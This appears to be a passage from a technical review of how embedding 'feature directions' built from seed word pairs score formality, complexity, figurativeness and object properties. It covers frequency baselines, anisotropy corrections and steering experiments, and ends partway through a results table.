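Newer work has mostly tested how models behave. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) put adjectives from four of the Wilkinson scales into sentences such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". Here *let alone* implies that lifting the huge rock is harder. They measured how much it shifted a model towards a follow-up consistent with that implication, compared with the same sentence containing *or*. They tested 36 models, and several modest ones, some with under 400 million parameters, showed the expected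 shift, but models trained on about as much text as a person encounters while growing up did not.

Some tasks need an amount as well as an order. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a large language model turns ten adverbs of intensity into numerical allocations. The numbers followed the expected order fairly well (rank correlation 0.845), but the ten adverbs produced only five distinct typical values. *Slightly*, *marginally*, *somewhat* and *mildly* each produced 0.50 in all 30 runs, and *drastically* and *dramatically* both had a typical value of 0.70.

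## Scoring complexity, formality and figurative language

Intensity is part of an adjective's meaning, whereas style is a choice between words that mean nearly the same thing, such as *hurry* and *expedite*. Niu and Carpuat (2017), in *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases*, looked for style in static embeddings. They reasoned that if two words share a meaning, something else must separate their vectors, and that style is a good candidate.

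### Style dimensions from unlabelled paraphrases

Niu and Carpuat trained word2vec on 1.6 billion words of English blogs and took 9,427 pairs of words from PPDB, a large database of automatically extracted paraphrases. They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, then used principal component analysis to find the lines along which the differences vary most. Nobody had marked which word in each pair was more formal, but the order hardly matters with this method, because swapping the words flips the difference vector and leaves it on the same line. Averaging the differences would not have worked, because vectors such as *centre* minus *center* and *program* minus *programme* point in roughly opposite directions and would cancel.

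The strongest component mixed formality with British and American usage. The blog pairs furthest along it included *centre*/*center* and *motorway*/*freeway*, but also *abolished*/*canceled*. The same mixture appeared with vectors trained on Google News. Later components were harder to interpret, and one mostly reflected pairs of *decreased* with *receded*, *fallen*, *declined* and *shrank*. PPDB contains many paraphrases of that kind, and the analysis picks up whatever varies most among the pairs, stylistic or not.

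To test the components, Niu and Carpuat took 399 synonym pairs from the writing manual *Choose the Right Word* and predicted which word in each pair was more formal. They trained a linear classifier on 105 formal and 138 informal seed words, giving it either the full vectors of 300 numbers or only the strongest components.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rarer word is more formal | 0.771 |
| Full word2vec vectors | 0.792 |
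| Best set of components (20) | 0.826 |

The 20 components get about 14 more pairs right than the full vectors. Niu and Carpuat tried every number of components from 1 to 300 and report the best accuracy on the test pairs, so part of that difference may be luck.

The first component alone beat the full vectors at every size tested, including the best, which scored 0.798. A classifier given one number per word can only learn which end of the scale is formal, so the 243 labelled seed words contributed a single bit of information to the ranking, and the rest came from the unlabelled paraphrases.

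Niu and Carpuat also tried a scoring rule from earlier work by Julian Brooke and colleagues. It takes a word's average similarity to the formal seeds and subtracts its average similarity to the informal ones. With dot products as the measure of similarity, this is the feature-direction method under another name:

(1/F) Σ v(w)·v(fᵢ) − (1/I) Σ v(w)·v(gⱼ) = v(w)·(f̄ − ḡ)

Here F and I are the numbers of formal and informal seeds, and f̄ and ḡ are their average vectors. With fewer than 28 components, this rule was about as accurate as the classifier.

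The classifier wrongly scored *crony* as much more formal than *friend*, probably because *crony* so often appears in "crony capitalism", and *capitalism* has a high formality score. It also wrongly scored *shiv* as more formal than *knife*, perhaps because Shiv is the name of a Hindu god. A static embedding combines all of a word's uses, so the formality of one sense affects the score for the others. Word frequency also played a part. The classifier confidently and correctly scored *littoral* as more formal than *beach*, which is far more common. But rarer words aren't always more formal, since *crony* is less formal than *friend* even though *friend* is at least 100 times as common.

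### Seven seed pairs for each property

Lyu and colleagues replaced the thousands of unlabelled paraphrases with seven labelled ones for each of three properties: complexity, formality and figurativeness. *Inducing Lexical Style Properties for Paraphrase and Genre Differentiation* (Pavlick and Nenkova, 2015) defines the first two and is the source of the formality seeds. It defines formal language as how one talks to a superior and casual language as how one talks to friends. Simple language is for children or non-native speakers, and complex language is for academics or experts. Figurative language, such as metaphors and idioms, means something other than the literal meaning of its words.

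Each subtraction takes the word with less of the property from the word with more, so the figurative direction includes *radiant* minus *bright*. The running text of the 2023 study gives this example backwards, as *bright* minus *radiant*. A direction built that way would point towards literal language and reverse every ranking, turning an accuracy of 72.9% into 27.1%. The reported accuracies are above 50%, so the error seems to affect only the printed example.

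Some of the formality seeds are odd. *Decade* for *ten years* is reasonable, but *foremost* can't replace *first of all* in most sentences, and it is hard to see *jesus* as the formal version of *my gosh*. The explanation is that Pavlick and Nenkova found the pairs automatically. They compared proceedings of the European Parliament with transcripts of telephone conversations and scored each phrase w by

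formality(w) = log( P(w | Parliament) / P(w | both corpora) )

They then searched PPDB for paraphrases with very different scores. A phrase counts as formal if it is relatively more common in Parliament, for whatever reason. Their published list of 14 formality pairs includes *megan* as the formal counterpart of *you there*.

Pavlick and Nenkova checked the scores against crowd workers' judgements of 3,000 paraphrase pairs. The scores identified the more formal phrase in 68% of all pairs, and in 72% of pairs in the tenth with the largest score gaps. At that rate, about two of seven mined pairs would point the wrong way. They would cancel two good pairs, leaving three sevenths of the shared part and the same amount of noise. In the earlier example, where each pair's leftover was three times as long as the shared part, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would fall from 0.66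 to 0.35. Lyu and colleagues' seeds look better than that, but reading through seven pairs takes only a few minutes, and replacing two bad ones could help more than adding several good ones.

Erk and Apidianaki took their formality seeds from human judgements of paraphrases instead. Their five pairs, with the less formal word first, are *winner*/*recipient*, *terrible*/*disastrous*, *membership*/*affiliation*, *highest*/*paramount* and *test*/*verify*. All are single words, which avoids the bias towards shorter phrases. However, some pairs differ in meaning as well as formality, since a recipient need not have won anything and something terrible need not be a disaster.

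The three properties also overlap. When Pavlick and Nenkova had people rate 900 sentences, formality and complexity had a rank correlation of 0.7. The exceptions included "Has Dr. Miller left the courtroom?", which is formal but simple, and a remark beginning "cuz if we have a fixed number of neurons", which is casual but complex. Seed pairs chosen for one property will often differ in the other too, and averaging will keep both differences.

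### From words to whole texts

Lyu and colleagues used five test sets, and the task in each is to say which of two texts is more complex, more formal or more figurative. Two sets contain words and phrases and cover complexity and formality. The other three contain sentences and cover all three properties. Random guessing would be right half the time.

A text usually has several words, so the word scores need combining. Mean pooling averages the words' cosines with the feature direction, and max pooling keeps only the highest:

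mean score = (1/n) Σ cos(v(wᵢ), d)

max score = maxᵢ cos(v(wᵢ), d)

Suppose we compare "The committee will get the documents" with "The committee will obtain the documents". In an invented set of static scores, *get* has −0.2, *obtain* has 0.3 and *committee* has 0.4, the highest in either sentence. Max pooling gives both sentences 0.4 and can't separate them. Mean pooling scores the second sentence higher by 0.5/6, or about 0.08. Max pooling also favours longer texts, because every extra word is another chance of a high score. It is useful for figurative language because a single striking word can make a sentence figurative, and averaging over twenty words would dilute that word's score. The accuracies below are for mean pooling.

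In a contextual model, a formal verb can also raise the scores of the words around it.

Lyu and colleagues tried single layers and averages over several layers. Because subtraction and averaging are both linear, a direction built from layer-averaged embeddings is just the average of the directions from the separate layers:

d̄ = (1/L) Σₗ dₗ

The resulting scores differ from the average of the single-layer scores because the dot product also compares each layer's text vector with every other layer's direction, and layers with longer vectors count for more. Averaging mainly protects against choosing a bad layer, which is useful here because the tests on adjectives showed that the best layer can vary a lot between datasets.

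### Accuracy on short texts and sentences

| Test | Best contextual model | Static embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, short texts | 86.2% | 84.8% |
| Formality, short texts | 68.7% | 76.8% |
| Formality, sentences | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 72.9% | 54.3% |

On short-text formality, even the best contextual model scored eight points below the static models, even though the contextual models were tuned over many more settings on the validation data. On short-text complexity, the contextual models led by only 1.4 points.

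Lyu and colleagues conclude that static embeddings are better for words and phrases and contextual ones for sentences. For formality that is clearly right. Going from short texts to sentences raises the static accuracy by 6 points and the contextual accuracy by 18, enough to reverse the order. A sentence gives both kinds of embedding more words to average, but only a contextual model can use the way the words fit together. A phrase such as *ten years* on its own is also unusual input for a model that learned from running text. Lyu and colleagues put part of the contextual models' weakness on short texts down to anisotropy, which can be partly corrected. For complexity, though, the best contextual model was slightly ahead on short texts too, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every property. (The sentence-formality result in the table comes from averaged layers.)

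The gap between static and contextual embeddings is largest on the figurative test, where static embeddings score 54.3%, little better than guessing, and a contextual model scores 72.9%. Many idioms consist of ordinary words, and the fixed vectors for *kick* and *bucket* don't show that "kick the bucket" means "die". The seeds may not help much either. *Radiant* is more literary than *bright*, but people also use it literally, and the contrast between the two isn't much like the contrast between an idiom and its plain equivalent. The contextual model's score is a little surprising given such seeds.

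Newer models also seem to separate idioms from ordinary sentences. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) searched the vectors of two small models for the individual numbers that best distinguish idiomatic from conventional sentences. It measured the separation by Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 1.94 in Llama-3.2-1B and 1.24 in Gemma-3-1B. If the values follow bell curves, then given a random idiomatic sentence and a random conventional one, a single number with a d of 1.94 would be enough to tell which is which about 92% of the time, and one with a d of 1.24 about 81%. These figures are not comparable with the 72.9%, because searching all the numbers in a vector for the best ones uses the labels much more heavily than averaging seven pairs, and the best of many candidates will look good partly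 by chance.

### How much is just word frequency?

Lyu and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses no embeddings and treats the rarer text as the more complex or more formal one. It scored 83.2% on short-text complexity and 61.0% on short-text formality.

For complexity, the baseline is only three points behind the best contextual model and 1.6 points behind static embeddings. Similar accuracies don't prove that the direction measures rarity, since two methods can be right about different pairs. But we can work out the least that the direction must add. Out of 100 pairs, frequency gets 83.2 right and 16.8 wrong. If the contextual direction were right wherever frequency is, it would need to correct only 3.0 of those 16.8 errors, or 18%, to reach 86.2. A direction that measured nothing but rarity would correct none. The same calculation gives these minimums for the other short-text results:

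| Direction | Lead over frequency | Least share of frequency's errors it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, contextual | 3.0 points | 18% |
| Complexity, static | 1.6 points | 10% |
| Formality, contextual | 7.7 points | 20% |
| Formality, static | 15.8 points | 41% |

The true shares could be much higher, and a complexity direction for words may largely measure rarity. Scoring the direction only on pairs in which the more complex text is the more common one would test this.

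Whether the direction's overlap with word rarity is a fault depends on the purpose. People find rare words hard partly because they seldom meet them, so a good measure of complexity should reflect rarity. The direction works for flagging difficult words for learners, though a table of word counts works almost as well and takes less computation. Its three-point lead over word counts is weak evidence that a model represents complexity separately from rarity.

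The evidence for the method is stronger for formality. The static direction corrects at least two fifths of the pairs that frequency gets wrong, and at sentence level the directions also do better than frequency can explain. The choice of seeds may have helped. Pavlick and Nenkova's score divides a phrase's frequency in Parliament by its frequency overall, so being rare everywhere doesn't raise a phrase's score. Their list includes the formal words *yes* (for *yeah*) and *father* (for *my dad*), neither of which is rare.

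Frequency is a better guide to formality on some datasets than on others. It reached 0.771 on Niu and Carpuat's synonyms, 16 points more than on Lyu and colleagues' short texts. The writing manual has many pairs of an everyday word and a bookish one, like *get* and *obtain*. Accuracy on formality therefore means little without the frequency baseline for the same pairs.

### What counts as a formal sentence

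The sentence-formality accuracy of 86.7% comes from GYAFC, a dataset in which annotators rewrote informal sentences from Yahoo Answers more formally. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the rewrites are not really formal. They had GPT-4o judge a sample of 1,000 sentences labelled formal against a strict definition, and only 98 passed. A classifier trained on conventional formality data had accepted 91.1% of all the sentences labelled formal in the dataset. In the original human ratings, the formal rewrites averaged only 0.38 on a scale from −3 to 3.

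The strict definition of formality is based on hedging, passive constructions and nouns in place of verbs, as in "It appears that an unexpected event occurred". "Blue is my favorite color" does not count as formal, though few people would call it slangy. Yu and colleagues class most such sentences as casual, a level between informal and formal.

The annotators mostly removed slang, misspellings and other surface marks of informality, so a direction could do well by recognising standard written English. That would also explain why static embeddings reach 82.8%, since a vector for *gonna* or *lol* carries the information without any context. The 86.7% is still a valid result for picking the more formal of two sentences, because a cleaned-up sentence is more formal than the original even if neither is very formal. But we don't know how well the direction would rank a polite email against a contract.

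Training on GYAFC has a similar effect on models that generate text. Yu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-nano to make informal sentences formal and judged its output by the strict definition. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.06 after training on GYAFC and 0.88 after training on their own smaller dataset, which has separate informal, casual and formal versions of each sentence.

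### Formality in current models

Newer or larger models do not necessarily have better embeddings for style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on tasks such as recognising an author, grouping texts by register and predicting grammatical features. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading models for comparing meaning, scored 34.7 overall, while RoBERTa-large, from 2019, scored 47.1 and the best model trained specifically for style scored 50.8. Even counting function words such as *the* and *you* gave 36.5. Training a model to give texts with the same meaning the same vector seems to remove information about style, so output embeddings may be a poor choice for scoring formality.

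However, the overall scores combine different kinds of tests. One test asks a model to match texts by style when another text shares the topic but not the style. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 23.1, slightly above RoBERTa-large at 20.7, and even the best model in the main comparison reached only 44.0. In all these models, similarity between whole texts mostly follows topic. Subtracting paraphrases is meant to remove topic, so a model could fail this test and still have a usable formality direction. In the more relevant probing test, linear classifiers predicted which of five bands a text fell into for features of grammar and wording. Their average accuracy was 57.9% with RoBERTa-large and 43.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. The newer Qwen model therefore retains some stylistic information, but less of it is easy to extract. Rivera Soto and colleagues did not test directions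 built from a few seed pairs.

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026) studies informality with word frequency held constant by using words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as *fire* in "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". Any difference between a contextual model's vectors for the two uses must come from the rest of the sentence. This is the reverse of a paraphrase pair, which keeps the meaning and changes the word.

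They collected 8,621 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian and ran them through Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. To analyse its internal vectors they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, here 131,072. For each language, they listed the 100 directions whose activity rose most often with slang:

Δᵢ = P(direction i is active | slang) − P(direction i is active | literal)

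Nine directions appeared in all three languages' lists at layer 9, and ten did at layer 20. When Kialy and colleagues shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 directions and the largest was 7, so chance is unlikely to explain the overlap. But most of the directions they found, about 210 at each layer, appeared in only one language's list.

They then averaged the ten shared directions from layer 20 and used the result to steer the model while it completed sentences like "In my opinion, the movie was". GPT-4o-mini rated how formal the completions were. Stronger steering towards slang lowered the ratings in all three languages, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.51. It also lowered them in six languages that were not used to find the directions, with correlations from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Across those six, average formality on a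 scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.55 with the strongest formal steering to 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. In a separate check with English and German, directions made from random dictionary entries had almost no effect.

The shared directions were more similar to each other at layer 20, where their average cosine was 0.152, than at layer 9, where it was 0.065. But steering worked somewhat better at layer 9, where the correlation for English was −0.62, compared with −0.51 at layer 20. The layer with the most similar directions is therefore not always the best one for steering.

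Steering is stronger evidence than ranking that the model uses these directions, because changing them changes what it writes. It is less clear that they represent informality alone. *Fire*, *sick* and the Russian word for *bomb* all become words of praise in slang, so the shift from the literal sense to the slang one is also a shift from neutral description to approval. One of the strongest shared directions promotes words such as *awesome* and *coolest*. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two senses can differ in meaning and emotion as well as register. Slang for bad or boring things would help separate informality from approval, just as negative adjectives helped test the intensity direction.

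The formality ratings also vary in quality across languages. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but at only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian, and nobody checked the other five languages this way. About a tenth of the steered completions switched language, mostly to English. The shared directions may therefore partly reflect an English idea of casual speech that the model applies to other languages, although many completions used local slang.

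## Correcting cosine scores when embeddings crowd together

Anisotropy, the crowding of a model's vectors into a narrow cone, may partly explain why contextual models judged the formality of short texts less accurately than static embeddings did. Lyu and colleagues tested three corrections for anisotropy. These raised accuracy on short texts by up to nine points but often lowered accuracy on sentences.

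### A few coordinates cause most of the crowding

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between random words from different sentences. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last of the 12 layers. BERT and ELMo vectors were also generally more crowded in higher layers. A cosine score therefore means little without this baseline. In a layer where random words average 0.99, two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average pair of random words.

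Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the crowding to individual coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could work out how much each coordinate contributes:

cos(u, v) = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

One of the 768 coordinates in BERT's layer 11 contributed 88% of the average cosine, and three coordinates in GPT-2's last layer together contributed 97%. No coordinate in word2vec or GloVe contributed much more than a tenth.

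A coordinate with the same large value for every word would raise all the cosines without changing which words are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and compared the new cosines with the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, so a single coordinate had largely determined which words counted as similar. The values of such coordinates often depended on whether the word was a full stop or came first in the input. Setting these coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet.

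### One large coordinate in a small example

In the invented space with axes for topic, formality and length, *kids* is at (3, 1, 2), *children* at (3, 2, 2) and *help* at (1, 0, 4). *Kids* has a cosine of 0.97 with *children* and 0.71 with *help*. If we give every word a fourth coordinate of 50, the cosines become 0.9998 and 0.998, and the difference nearly disappears.

Scores on a feature direction are less vulnerable to crowding, because subtracting one seed from another cancels the 50 in the fourth coordinate. The formality direction is then (0, 2, 0, 0), and *kids* and *children* score 0.02 and 0.04, compared with 0.27 and 0.49 without the fourth coordinate. *Children* still ranks as more formal.

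The ranking can change when the large coordinate differs between words. If it is 20 for *kids* and 50 for *children*, their cosine scores are 0.049 and 0.040, so *kids* ranks as more formal. Their dot products with the direction are still 2 and 4, but the cosine also divides by the length of each embedding, which is much greater for *children*.

The large coordinate can also distort the direction. If the seed words vary on that coordinate, a few pairs may not be enough to average the variation out. If an average difference of 6 remained, the direction would be (0, 2, 0, 6), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with the formality axis.

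### Three corrections and their results

Lyu and colleagues applied each correction to the seed texts and to the words they scored. Let μ be the mean of the seed vectors, σⱼ their standard deviation on coordinate j, and u₁, u₂, … their principal components in decreasing order of variance. The corrected vector x′ is as follows.

All-but-the-top, which removes the mean and the top k components:

x′ = x − μ − Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (uᵢ · x) uᵢ

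Standardization, which puts all the coordinates on the same scale:

x′ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Ranking, which replaces each number by its position in the order of the vector's own numbers:

x′ⱼ = rank of xⱼ within x

Ranking the coordinates turns (3, 1, 2, 50) into (3, 1, 2, 4), so the large one no longer dominates. For all-but-the-top, k was one hundredth of the number of coordinates, or 7 for the smaller models and 10 for the larger ones.

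The table gives the accuracy with mean pooling and a single layer. Lyu and colleagues chose the best model and layer using validation data.

| Test | Uncorrected | Standardization | All-but-the-top | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, short texts | 86.2% | 90.4% | 80.3% | 85.6% |
| Formality, short texts | 68.7% | 74.1% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| Complexity, sentences | 76.5% | 73.9% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
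| Formality, sentences | 82.4% | 80.6% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Figurativeness, sentences | 72.9% | 68.3% | 70.9% | 71.8% |

On short-text complexity, the direction gets 47 more of the 1,108 pairs right after standardization. This strengthens the evidence that the direction measures more than word rarity. Word frequency gets 83.2% of the pairs right, so the standardized direction must be right on at least 43% of the pairs that frequency gets wrong, up from at least 18% before standardization.

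On short-text formality, max pooling gives the highest accuracy, 80.9% after standardization, up from 71.7% before. Static embeddings reach 76.0% with max pooling and 76.8% with mean pooling. The corrected contextual models fall short of static embeddings only with mean pooling, by one pair out of 367, although Lyu and colleagues describe short-text formality as the one case where the corrected models don't beat static embeddings.

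Each of the three corrections lowers all three sentence results in the table. The largest drop is on formality with averaged layers, where all-but-the-top reduces accuracy from 86.7% to 63.0%.

Lyu and colleagues also report the average change over all 127 combinations of model and layer, in percentage points:

| Test | Standardization | All-but-the-top | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, short texts | +3.9 | −5.9 | +0.1 |
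| Formality, short texts | +5.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Complexity, sentences | −3.6 | −5.0 | −1.1 |
| Formality, sentences | +9.3 | −8.2 | +1.0 |
| Figurativeness, sentences | −0.7 | +4.3 | −0.3 |

For formality in sentences, standardization lowers the best result by 1.8 points but raises the average across layers by 9.3. When the best layer is unknown, standardizing is therefore worthwhile for formality and for complexity in short texts, but not for complexity in sentences.

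### Subtracting the mean only changes lengths

Two of the corrections begin by subtracting the mean. This has no effect on the feature direction, because the mean cancels within each pair:

(aᵢ − μ) − (bᵢ − μ) = aᵢ − bᵢ

It also changes every text's dot product with the direction by the same amount:

d · (x − μ) = d · x − d · μ

The term d · μ does not depend on the text, so a ranking by projection stays the same. A ranking by cosine can change, but only because the cosine now divides by the length of x − μ instead of the length of x.

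Subtracting the mean can be enough to correct a ranking. In the example where *kids* has 20 on the large coordinate and *children* has 50, suppose the mean is 35 there and 0 elsewhere. After subtraction, the values are −15 and 15, the two vectors have nearly equal lengths, and *children* again scores about twice as high as *kids* (0.129 against 0.065). Subtraction would help less if one word were much further from the mean than the other.

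### Fourteen texts are too few for removing components

Lyu and colleagues wanted to keep the method light, so they estimated the mean, the standard deviations and the components from the 14 seed texts alone. This is a serious problem for all-but-the-top, because 14 vectors span at most 13 dimensions after centring, and the feature direction lies entirely within them. Removing 7 components leaves 6 of those dimensions, so a direction spread evenly over all 13 would keep 68% of its length. Removing 10 leaves 3, and the same direction would keep 48%.

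Removing seven components would delete the direction completely if the seed pairs were perfect, with every formal text equal to its casual partner plus the same vector s. The centred texts would then span only seven dimensions, six for the differences between the seven topics and one for s. In real pairs, each difference also includes variation specific to that pair, so part of the direction survives, but much of that part may come from the pair-specific variation.

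The average losses on complexity and on formality in sentences fit this account, but the rise from 68.7% to 76.6% on short-text formality does not. The average change on short-text formality is close to zero, so some models and layers must have gained while others lost.

All-but-the-top works better with more text. Timkey and van Schijndel estimated the components to remove from a whole corpus and found that removing seven generally brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity. Removing seven failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and in RoBERTa removing only one worked better.

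Standardization makes better use of 14 texts. It divides each coordinate of the direction by that coordinate's standard deviation, σⱼ, which expresses the gap between the formal and casual averages in standard deviations. A coordinate that varies widely for reasons unrelated to formality then gets little weight. Suppose the last coordinate of the distorted direction (0, 2, 0, 6) has a standard deviation of 15 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Standardization changes the direction to (0, 2, 0, 0.4) and raises its cosine with the formality axis from 0.32 to 0.98.

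The estimates are still rough, since a standard deviation computed from 14 values is typically off by about a fifth. The seeds are also isolated words and phrases, and their vectors may vary differently from those of words in sentences, which could explain some of the losses on sentences. Timkey and van Schijndel used estimates from a whole corpus, and standardization was the most reliable correction they tried. It improved agreement with human ratings in every layer except the early ones of BERT. A few thousand ordinary sentences would probably give better estimates of μ and σ than the seeds do.

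### Cosine and common words

Cosines also tend to be lower for common words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. Zhou and colleagues predicted "same" when the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word passed 0.8, a cutoff tuned on training data. In the tenth of the examples with the most frequent words, they predicted "same" for 25% of the pairs, while the experts had labelled 54% "same". Frequent words tend to have more senses, but the link between frequency and low cosines remained after the researchers controlled for the number of senses.

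The likely reason is that BERT's vectors for a common word are more scattered than those for a rare word. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball that contains all ten vectors. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Simply adjusting for frequency doesn't solve the problem. When they used cosine to predict human ratings on a second dataset, adding frequency as a predictor raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

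Scatter also affects feature scores when a researcher averages a word's vectors over several sentences. More scattered vectors have a shorter average, and dividing by a shorter length moves the cosine further from zero. Projection avoids this distortion because it doesn't divide by the average's length. For example, ten vectors of length one with an average pairwise cosine of 0.8 have a mean of length 0.91, while ten with an average cosine of 0.6 have a mean of length 0.80. If two such words had equal projections onto the feature direction, the cosine of the more scattered word would be about 13% further from zero.

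### Do concepts avoid the high-variance directions?

Removing the directions of greatest variance does little harm if the property of interest lies in other directions. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested where such properties lie in 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They built 27 feature directions, covering grammar, meaning and translation, by averaging the differences between the last-layer vectors of word pairs.

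They measured variance in each model's unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's vector into a score for every possible next word. They ordered the matrix's principal directions from highest to lowest variance and checked whether each feature direction had a proportionate share in the high-variance ones. A negative score means it had less. The average score was −0.282, and all 17 models had negative scores.

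Random directions also have negative scores, from −0.16 to −0.28, because a small number of directions hold much of the variance and a random direction has little of its length along any small group of directions. Compared with matched random directions, the feature directions were less aligned with high-variance directions in 13 of the 17 models, by 0.082 on average. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Chance therefore accounts for over two thirds of the headline figure, and the remaining effect is modest.

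Differences between rows of the unembedding matrix show the opposite tendency. In four models, concept pairs averaged about +0.07 and random word pairs about −0.10. The result for contextual vectors therefore doesn't apply to static ones.

The findings give some support to removing a few high-variance directions estimated from a lot of text, though the variance of the unembedding matrix differs from the variance of the vectors that a correction would change. They don't support removing components estimated from seed pairs, because a researcher chooses those texts to differ in the property.

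### Crowding in newer models

Newer language models still have dominant coordinates. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports between 4 and 38 of them, out of thousands of coordinates, in the last layers of eight models. In most of the models, they help to predict frequent words such as *the*. Setting them to zero cut a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%, but a Gemma model's only from 48.4% to 48.0%. These coordinates are therefore often useful to the model, but information about the next word is mostly a nuisance when we want to score the current one.

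The degree of crowding varies between models and depends partly on training. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) recommends Llama-based models adapted to read text in both directions and trained contrastively as the most robust against crowding. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart.

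*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 models, including several made to produce output embeddings. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Average cosine of random texts | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
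| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

The last three are embedding models. E5-large has a high average cosine but no dominant coordinate, because its vectors share a large mean and vary fairly evenly around it. Relying on one measure can therefore be misleading. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) also distinguishes a shared mean from uneven variance, noting that IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread, stays the same when every vector shifts by the same amount.

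Parupudi removed the top ten components from each model and compared its cosines with human labels for pairs of texts. In the nine models with the most dominant coordinates, the average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten it fell by 0.014, so their leading components contained useful information. Comparing ranks instead of values raised the correlation by 0.053 in the first nine models but did not raise it in the other ten.

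*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found a shared mean in 38 current embedding models. Removing its direction clearly improved classification in 29 of them and clearly harmed none, but the sample favoured models with large means. In a closer test of five models, the average gain over all tasks was at most 0.7 points. Whitening, a stronger correction that equalizes the variance in all directions, lowered the scores of all five by 0.6 to 5.2 points. It also lowers agreement with human ratings in Gemma.

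A shared mean matters even less for a feature direction. Ren and colleagues checked 29 embedding models and found that 28 return vectors of length one. For such vectors, cosine and projection give the same ranking, and subtracting the mean leaves a ranking by projection unchanged. A user of these models can therefore ignore the shared mean, however high the cosines between unrelated texts are. (Rescaling the vectors to length one after the subtraction could still change the order.)

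Some embedding models take a prompt along with the text, and crowding can also depend on that prompt. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with prompts for different tasks. The IsoScore of gte-Qwen2, which would be 1 if the embeddings were spread perfectly evenly, was 0.078 with prompts for judging similarity and 0.005 with prompts for classification. Seeds and scored texts should therefore have the same prompt, because a difference in prompts could affect the scores.

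## Predicting the size and danger of objects, and what to do when seed words fail

Unlike formality, size and danger are properties of the things that words name, not of the words themselves. Text gives only indirect evidence about them, since people rarely write that a whale is bigger than a hamster. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) used antonyms as seed pairs to test whether feature directions can still recover what people believe about objects.

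### Antonym directions for 52 combinations

Grand and colleagues used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on about 42 billion words of web text. They chose three seed words for each end of a scale, such as *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*. They subtracted each word's vector at one end from each word's vector at the other, averaged the nine differences, and projected the vectors for object names onto the average. They used the same size direction for animals, mythological creatures, cities and US states. They tested 52 category-property pairs, drawn from nine categories and 17 properties, and most categories had 50 members.

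For each combination, 25 people rated the objects on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. The median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, and the median pairwise accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Disagreement among the raters explains little of the shortfall. When Grand and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves' ratings had a median correlation of 0.94. (They had already dropped four combinations, including clothing by size, because raters barely agreed on them.)

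In 32 of the 52 combinations, both the correlation and the pairwise accuracy were significantly better than chance. The table gives the correlations for some of the properties and counts the other combinations as failures.

| Property | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 | none |
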